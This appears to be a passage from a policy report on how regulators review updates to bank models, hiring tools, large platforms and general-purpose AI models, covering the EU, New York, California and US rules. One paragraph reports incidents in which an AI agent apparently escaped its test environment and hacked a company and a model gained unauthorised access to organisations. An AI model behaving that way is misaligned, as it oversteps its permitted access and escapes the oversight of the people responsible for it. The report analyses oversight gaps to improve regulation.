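The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, announced that it would assess model changes after banks introduce them rather than before (ECB, 2026). Since 1 October, banks have been able to introduce a material change shortly after they submit a complete application, as A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) explains. The ECB caps the capital benefit until it has validated the change, according to CeFPro's *ECB Moves Faster on Bank Risk Model Approvals* (2026).

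Zawya reported that, under the old procedure, banks sometimes had to run the old and new models side by side for long periods. This was expensive, but it produced the comparison that someone investigating a disputed update would want.

### Who checks the sorting

The bank classifies its own changes, and three groups can correct it. The first is its validation unit, whose staff test the models but do not build them. Under the 2014 rule, the supervisor receives the unit's report only with an application for permission, so it receives no report on a change that the bank wrongly classed as minor. The draft would require an independent internal review of the classification of every change, including those that need only notice.

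Internal auditors then check whether the developers and validators follow the bank's procedures. EU banking law requires the auditors to review the rating systems at least once a year.

Of the three, only the supervisor is outside the bank. It can use the two months after a prior notice to reclassify the change as material, and it can send inspectors. The faster procedure makes the internal checks more important because, as KPMG notes, quick approval depends on credible confirmation from the bank's own controls.

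The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations that tested how well those controls worked at 65 banks, starting in 2016. Investigators found more than 5,800 faults that the banks had to correct, and rated about 30% of them as severe. For models of loans to households and small businesses, 95% of the investigations that examined estimates of loss after default found at least one severe fault in those estimates.

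The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but 74% of the 253 decisions it had issued or was preparing limited how a bank could use a model. It estimated that these limits and the model changes it approved during the project would raise the risk-weighted amounts under the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion.

Supervisors had already approved these models and banks had validated them internally, so the number of severe faults is strong evidence for external inspection. It is weaker evidence that banks deliberately understated their risks, because some findings came from unclear rules or from differences in how national supervisors interpreted them. The ECB imposed limits where a fault left a bank with too little capital, so the 12% rise does not show how often the models had called for too much.

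Apart from the individual models themselves, the most common subjects of findings included the validation units' work and the management of model changes, both part of the system meant to sort updates correctly.

### Machine learning in the models

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025, after banks asked for clarification. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), a bank must be able to explain a machine learning model adequately, and the model's performance must justify its complexity. If a neural network predicts defaults only slightly better than a simple formula, the bank may struggle to justify using it.

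Under the EBA's draft, replacing a simple linear model with a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) or a neural network would always need permission, even if the capital total stayed the same. The EBA reasons that a more complex model is harder to interpret and challenge.

Some banks told the EBA that the rules could discourage machine learning, because these models may need frequent updates. The EBA replied that credit risk does not normally change quickly, so a model's parameters should be fairly stable. It expects banks to analyse the reason for frequent updates, and banks must still classify every update. This argument is harder to apply to a chatbot or a fraud detector, because users or fraudsters may change their behaviour every week.

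### The American guidance

American supervisors took a broader approach in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7, which covered models used throughout a bank, including those for lending and pricing. The supervisors asked banks to keep an inventory showing when each model was last updated and who was responsible for it, and to validate material changes. They also asked banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every alteration for auditors. The guidance set no numerical thresholds, and banks did not have to report each change.

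*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The three regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its main idea is materiality, which depends on how much a model affects the bank's business and what the bank uses it for. A bank may only need to identify an immaterial model, monitor it and watch for signs that it has become more important.

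The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much less demanding about records. It describes a model inventory as common industry practice and contains no equivalent of the old passage on logging changes to code. It also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Many banks will probably keep their logs anyway, but examiners who find gaps in those logs will have less to cite.

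The guidance covers other kinds of AI but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that these tools remain subject to the general rules on risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". As of 9 July, the request was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

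The EU regulation would not cover BankGPT, the imaginary mortgage assistant from the section on audit-trail design, because it does not set capital, and the American guidance would not cover it because it is generative AI. Both could cover a simple statistical model that predicts defaults, though its behaviour after an update is much easier to predict than BankGPT's.

### Hiring and medicine have no common measure

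The EU thresholds work because the rule is mainly meant to ensure that a bank has enough capital, which can be measured in euros. They do not measure harm to borrowers. If a bank used the same model to decide who gets a loan, an update could turn away many more people from one group without changing the bank's capital figure. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and a capital figure would be of little help in judging updates to the systems on that list.

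For a hiring tool, the choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose an investigator reruns 1,000 past applications, 100 of them from people with career breaks, under the January and February instructions from the running example:

| Measure | January | February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | None |
| Applicants with career breaks who pass | 46 of 100 | 34 of 100 | Down 12 points |
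| Applicants whose result differs between the two | | 144 of 1,000 | 14.4% |

A threshold based on the total number of passes would put the February instruction in the lowest class. The other two measures would show a large change, although some of the 144 results that differed might come from ordinary variation between runs. Rerunning the January version twice would show how many.

The bank rule partly addresses the same problem. A bank needs permission to change its criteria for rating borrowers if the change significantly alters their ranking, even if the total stays the same, but the bank itself defines "significantly".

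Medical systems often make two kinds of error, with no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The sepsis model tested with AEGIS gained about 10 percentage points of sensitivity, but its false alarms more than doubled. To combine these changes into one figure, someone would have to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional case of sepsis caught.

Medical companies also measure the effect of a change less precisely than banks. A bank can usually calculate the effect on all its loans, whereas a medical company has to estimate it from a sample of patients. The interval for Fibresolve's change in sensitivity was more than 10 points wide, so sorting such updates by a 5-point threshold would have depended largely on chance.

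Several parts of the bank rule work without a common measure. A regulator could require a hiring company to report every update with its reason, choose the higher class when in doubt, count related edits together and give notice before weakening a test. To set thresholds, the regulator would need several measures, including results for each group that an update might harm, and crossing the threshold on any one of them should trigger a review.

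### Changes sized to fall below a threshold

A bank that expects a fall of 5.2% has a reason to adjust the change until the fall is 4.9%. The bank may do this honestly, by accepting a more cautious model to avoid a delay. Either way, the supervisor learns of the change only afterwards.

The EBA wants to make splitting harder by defining what counts as one change. Under its draft, a bank would have to combine changes made at the same time and changes of the same nature, unless it had notified the supervisor of a plan to phase them in over more than a year. The rule would cover the flats and houses in the example.

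It might not cover unrelated changes made months apart, which can add up as they do in medical devices. Five falls of 4% in a model's part of the total would each stay below the threshold for prior notice, but together they would amount to a fall of 18.5%, which would need permission if made as a single change. The supervisor receives all five figures and could add them up, but the rule does not require the comparison with the last approved version that the FDA recommends.

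Combining changes could create a different loophole. A bank might pair a change that lowers its total by €2 billion with an unrelated one that raises it by €0.6 billion, and report a net fall of €1.4 billion. For the mortgage model above, the bank would then not need permission. The draft requires a breakdown showing the effect of each combined change, so a supervisor who reads the breakdown should notice.

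Supervisors could also look for gaming across many banks. Small changes are more common than large ones, so the number of changes should decline gradually as their size increases. If there were many falls of 4.5% to 5% and hardly any of 5% to 5.5%, banks would probably be designing changes to stay just under the 5% threshold. The same check would work for hiring tools if companies had to report the measured effect of every update, including those they considered minor.

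The ECB's cap on the capital benefit also reduces the temptation, because a bank that gets a material change into use quickly still has to wait for the full saving. The benefit of an update to a hiring tool is harder to delay, because the company's customers start using the new version at once. Any mistake then harms applicants before a reviewer has seen it.

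## Yearly outside audits: New York's hiring-tool law and the EU's platform rules

New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act both require an outside audit every year, whether or not the system has changed. The bank rules, by contrast, apply each time a model changes. Under both the New York and EU laws, the company being audited normally hires the auditor.

### New York's bias audit

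New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law would cover the tool in the running example, because the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60.

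The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the city's examples, 412 of 797 white applicants pass (51.7%), compared with 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

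The federal "four-fifths" rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers do not have to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department, which enforces the law, has no list of approved auditors and no definition of a statistically significant audit. In another of the city's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median.

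The required groups do not include people with career breaks. Suppose that 450 of the 1,000 applicants in the previous section's invented rerun were women, including 80 of the 100 people with career breaks:

| Measure | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Women who pass | 220 of 450 (48.9%) | 215 of 450 (47.8%) |
| Men who pass | 280 of 550 (50.9%) | 285 of 550 (51.8%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.96 | 0.92 |
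| Applicants with career breaks who pass | 46 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Their pass rate ÷ everyone else's | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The published ratio for women would be 0.92, which looks acceptable. An auditor could also calculate the 0.66, but the rules don't require it.

### When the tool changes between audits

Neither the law nor the city's rules require a new audit after an update. An employer whose tool was audited on 1 February could add the new instruction on 11 February and rely on the old results for almost a year. An applicant might argue that a heavily altered tool is a new, unaudited tool, but the rules do not define when an update creates a new tool.

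The public summary would not reveal the update either. It has to give the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool, but it doesn't have to give the version. An employer that adopted the tool in 2024 could publish the same starting date after fifty updates.

Even the next audit might not isolate the instruction's effect. Auditors normally have to use the tool's results for real applicants, so an audit on 11 June that covered the previous year would mix eight months of results from before the instruction with four from after it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers may limit the data to particular dates if the summary explains the choice. An employer could therefore test only the latest version, or leave out a bad month.

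Several employers can also share one audit if each contributes its own data. This gives the auditor a larger sample, but if the employers use different instructions or pass marks, the combined ratio may not describe any of them.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers they checked in autumn 2023, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice, and 11 had published both.

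The other 373 employers, for which the students found no audit, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, or may have decided that theirs fall outside the law. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have posted an audit that the students missed. Some may have been breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may differ for other kinds of job.

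Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that clients withhold audits because the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the tools that employers use.

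In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a critical review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of them never reached the right department. One test caller was advised to complain to the employer.

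The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. The shortage of complaints does little to support the department's reply,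 because most test calls to the helpline were misdirected.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. In May 2026, a city council bill proposed an AI oversight office with its own complaints portal. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the bias audit.

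*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, August 2026) still described the yearly audit as a core duty for New York employers. In Connecticut, employers will have to tell people about automated tools from October 2027 but will not have to audit them. Courts may consider bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test anyway.

### The EU's audits of very large platforms

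The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires much broader yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The AI Act does not classify the recommender systems that choose posts and videos for these users as high-risk, so its rules on logs and substantial modifications do not apply to those systems.

As Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, under Article 37 of the EU's platform rules, each platform hires and pays an auditor to check its compliance with a long list of duties, from publishing content moderation figures to assessing risks to society. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, algorithms, test environments, staff and premises.

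The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor without enough evidence can decline to reach a conclusion but must explain why.

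If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond to the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it justifies the decision and proposes another way to comply.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess their risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health every year, and also before they launch any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. TikTok withdrew its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU, which Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, cites as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks the pre-launch assessment.

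It is hard to decide which changes count as critical. The first auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out an extra assessment, but none of them judged whether a particular launch should have had one. Each platform therefore decides how serious its own changes are, much as the maker of a hiring tool does under the AI Act.

### What the audits found

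The first 19 platforms published their audits in late 2024. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of them. Wikipedia was the exception. The table gives the number of duties in each category for six of the platforms, as counted by Zornetta:

| Platform | Auditor | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
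| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

It would be a mistake to rank the platforms by these numbers, because the auditors used different criteria and covered different periods.

Some of the audits found errors. Zalando's auditor recalculated figures in the company's public report from its internal data and got different numbers. LinkedIn's auditor had a legal right to see everything but could not verify the company's figures, because LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind them.

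The weaknesses were mostly in how auditors judged what they saw. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY often copied the text of the law as its criteria for auditing Facebook and added Facebook's own definitions. For one rule, Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook meets the deadline, but not whether 72 hours is fast enough.

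EY also declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. Those algorithms are what an outsider would most want examined after an update.

The EU's detailed rules set no common benchmarks, and the Commission wanted to leave auditors room to develop good practice. During the consultation, large audit firms had objected that if auditors had to write their own criteria, the results would be hard to compare and the auditors' independence might suffer. Holznagel thinks the firms should interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree, as courts do. I find this persuasive for vague words such as "timely", but common benchmarks would still help readers compare two platforms, or the same platform in two years.

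Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* was more favourable, calling the reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. That can be true even if the audits were weak, since there had been so little outside checking before. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. Content moderation duties received the most negative opinions in that round.

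### Auditors who depend on their clients

X's audits are the clearest sign that a platform's power to choose its auditor matters. In the first round, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give a platform negative conclusions on how it managed risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating, might reach a different view. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

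BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel objects that Article 37 gives auditors no right to skip these duties, and that an investigation is a reason to examine them more closely. The objection seems right, because an auditor could state a conclusion based on the available evidence and warn that the Commission might have more.

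X's change of auditor is only one case. Booking.com kept Deloitte after 17 negative findings, and only two of the 19 platforms, X and AliExpress, changed auditors. This could mean that most platforms tolerate criticism, or that most auditors were lenient enough that platforms kept them. FTI, the stricter auditor, was not always right either. It found that X gave researchers the data access the law requires, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

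Wright and colleagues cite older research on air pollution, including work by Duflo and colleagues, which found that regulated companies and outside auditors had reported false data. In New York, a client can also benefit from an honest audit by publishing it only if the result is good. The city doesn't collect the audits centrally, so nobody notices the missing ones. If auditors had to send each report to the city and the client at the same time, an employer could no longer hide a bad result by leaving it off its website.

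### A yearly audit of a system that changes every week

Suppose a hiring tool is updated every week, and 100 men and 100 women apply each week. Normally 50 of the men and 48 of the women pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.96. Then a faulty update cuts the number of women who pass to 25 a week for two weeks, until another update fixes it.

The ratio is 0.50 during those two weeks, but over the whole year the women's pass rate is 47.1% and the ratio is 0.94. The audit would look almost normal, even though about 46 women failed because of the fault.

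An auditor who knew which version had scored each applicant could examine each week separately and would probably notice this fault. Smaller faults would be much harder to find. With 100 men and 100 women, chance can produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between their pass rates (at 95% confidence), so one week's results cannot reliably distinguish a fair tool from one with a ratio of 0.8. Pooling a full year's results reduces that margin to about two points but measures only the average of 52 versions.

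Auditing only the current version would avoid the averaging, but the results would be out of date within a week. Running the same applications through the old and new versions before each release, as suggested earlier for software patches, avoids both problems.

A yearly audit is better suited to catching small losses that add up over many updates, such as a fall in the ratio for women from 0.96 to 0.88 over three years. The auditor can also check a sample of the year's updates, as a vehicle authority may under Regulation No. 156. Local Law 144 does not require this check or the records it would need, which is one reason to schedule reviews by how fast a system changes instead of by a fixed date.

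## General-purpose models: what the EU code, California and New York require after an update

The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as GPT and Claude, combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by a change. The same model may run inside a hiring tool, a hospital's record system and a bank's chatbot, so one update by its supplier can alter all three. But the rules are mostly about catastrophic risks, so a supplier can follow them without testing whether an update made the hiring tool less fair.

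### The EU code: a new report before a material change

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet these duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

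The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report". In it, the provider explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The report also contains the system instructions, the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test.

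The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasoning has been "materially undermined". The examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
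- better test methods, or other evidence that the original assessment was materially wrong

Only the first involves an update to the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. It then has five business days after approving the report internally to give the AI Office access. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it has an interim report and believes the provider is acting in good faith. An update can therefore reach users before the AI Office has read about it, and the office does not have to approve it.

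For its most capable models, the provider must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

Each updated report includes a changelog, which lists changes to the report, not to the model. A provider that made 40 small edits to its system instructions, all of which it considered immaterial, would not have to list them. The provider must keep track of its key decisions about risk, but it can leave that information scattered across files until the AI Office asks for it. The chapter does not require a tamper-evident log.

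### Outside evaluators and the exemption for similar models

The full risk assessment normally includes tests by both the provider's staff and independent outside evaluators. A material update therefore usually requires outside testing, which the AI Act does not require for an update to a hiring tool. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most of these tests. Where appropriate, evaluators also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do.

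The provider chooses the evaluators, but they must be financially independent of it. If the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

After release, the provider must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the provider may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The auditors in New York whose clients suppressed their reports did not have these protections.

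None of this outside testing is necessary for a model that is similarly safe to a "safe reference model". To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
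3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The exemption spares providers a month of outside tests for a trivial update, but it could let small increases in risk add up. Suppose outsiders test version A, and version B then scores one point higher on a test of hacking skills. The provider calls the increase minor and skips outside testing. Once the provider has done its own full assessment of B and the AI Office has the report, B can serve as the reference for version C. After five such steps, the current model is five points above the last version that outsiders tested.

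The criteria do not appear to rule this out, because they do not require outsiders to have tested the reference model. But the provider must justify each use of the exemption in its report, so the AI Office could notice the pattern. It could then ask for a comparison with the last version outsiders tested. The FDA similarly recommends comparing a device with the version it authorised.

### When changing someone else's model makes a company its provider

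A software company that fine-tunes a supplier's model may become a provider of a general-purpose model itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include one method of calculating this from the hardware and another from the model's architecture. A common estimate of the second kind is:

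training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The result is in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters, which its supplier trained on 15 trillion tokens:

| | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
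| Fine-tuning on old job applications | 200 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The company would have to do 25,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it.

Suppliers often keep their training compute secret. If the company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the model in the example has no systemic risk, the company would reach the threshold with about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A company planning a large project therefore has a reason to ask the supplier for the compute figure.

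Compute is easy to count, but it doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning. The code lists fine-tuning as a way to attack a model's safeguards, and such an attack can use very little compute. The compute threshold also doesn't change the hiring tool's status. Its maker is still the provider of a high-risk system and must still judge whether the fine-tuning was a substantial modification of the system.

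The one-third rule applies only to downstream companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that when the original provider trains its model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and "never a new model". The provider's changes therefore count as an update to the existing model however much training they involve, and the duty to reassess depends on whether the change is material.

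### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

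Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases.

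*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. But when the Commission requests information, it gets only what the company has on file. To check an update independently, the Commission would have to use its power to test the model.

### California and New York: reports without a required audit

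California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that the report summarises the developer's risk assessments and the role of any third-party evaluators. The developer may remove trade secrets.

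A requirement to describe the role of outside evaluators does not oblige a developer to hire any. A developer that used none could say so and still publish a complete report. Readers would at least learn that nobody outside the developer had checked the results.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so developers have to interpret the term themselves.

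SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use yet. Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives the schedule as every three months, or another reasonable interval that the developer specifies. These summaries could reveal problems well before a release, since a company may use a model internally for months. But the company writes the summaries, and the office does not receive the underlying test results with them.

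New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on what developers publish and report.

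### One supplier update, from the laboratory to the employer

Suppose the supplier of the model behind the hiring tool trains it further and makes the new version the default on 1 March. The supplier has signed the EU code and considers the change material, so it reassesses the risks and hires outside evaluators. The code names four risks that every assessment must cover: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The supplier must also consider other risks, including discrimination, but only on a very large scale, so it has no particular reason to test how the new version scores applicants with career breaks.

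| | What it learns | Can it keep the old version? | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Everything in its own records | Yes, and it decides when to retire it | Large-scale risks, if the change is material |
| Maker of the hiring tool | The supplier's updated documentation, and answers to further questions | Until the supplier retires it, if the contract allows | Whether the tool still meets the high-risk requirements, from December 2027 |
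| Employer | What the maker passes on | Only if the maker offers it | How the tool performs in use, from December 2027 |

The code's transparency chapter requires suppliers to keep their documentation current for companies that build on their models. A company can ask for more information if it explains why it needs it, and Freshfields reports that the supplier normally has to answer within 14 days. That may be too slow for a toolmaker that gets only Microsoft's minimum of two weeks' notice, because it could send its questions on the first day and not receive the answers until the day the model changes.

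Freshfields adds that suppliers must protect this documentation from "unintended alterations". A backup would meet much of that requirement but would not stop a supplier from deliberately rewriting an old entry, so the toolmaker should save its own dated copy of each version. If the supplier will not provide the information at all, the toolmaker can complain through a channel that, according to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened for companies in its position.

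The employer is in a weaker position because the supplier's duties under the transparency chapter are to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, not to those companies' customers. An employer that wants notice of a new model, or a few more weeks with the old one, has to put that in its contract with the toolmaker. The employer may be the only one of the three with the job applications needed for a realistic test.

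A hospital has more protection if the tool is a medical device. In the United States, the FDA's rules on changes also apply to a supplier's new model, so a manufacturer would be wise to use a model it can keep fixed.

### Amodei's proposal and the objection to it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants outside testing to become compulsory in the United States. In June 2026, he argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for several catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law based on five principles, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the laboratories.

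Embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access", so they could see updates that the company had classed as minor, and perhaps testers' objections that never reached the final report. An auditor who visits once a year would need an excellent log to find either. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. Such evaluators would still need some protection from the company, since people who work beside its staff every day may grow reluctant to criticise them.

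Amodei also proposes a wait before a new model helps to build the next one. The law would set it at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has started with 14 (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The wait would give evaluators time to examine the model, but it applies to AI development, not sales, so a hospital or employer would get no extra time to test an update.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic already has evaluators and can easily afford audits that might seriously harm a small rival.

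One reply is to exempt small companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million from many of their requirements, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Large customers might, for example, demand the same paperwork from every supplier. The objection is also stronger if the leading laboratories choose the evaluators and write the tests, because they could shape both to suit themselves. That would be harder if a public body did this work and charged each company according to its size.

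PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Congress nor Trump was rushing to act on the industry's warnings. Later that month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Mills, the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

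## A proposal for graded audits and a review calendar

Amodei wants a law that makes outside audits compulsory. Any such law has to specify how deep an audit should go, how often it should happen and how long its findings remain valid. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests answers for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

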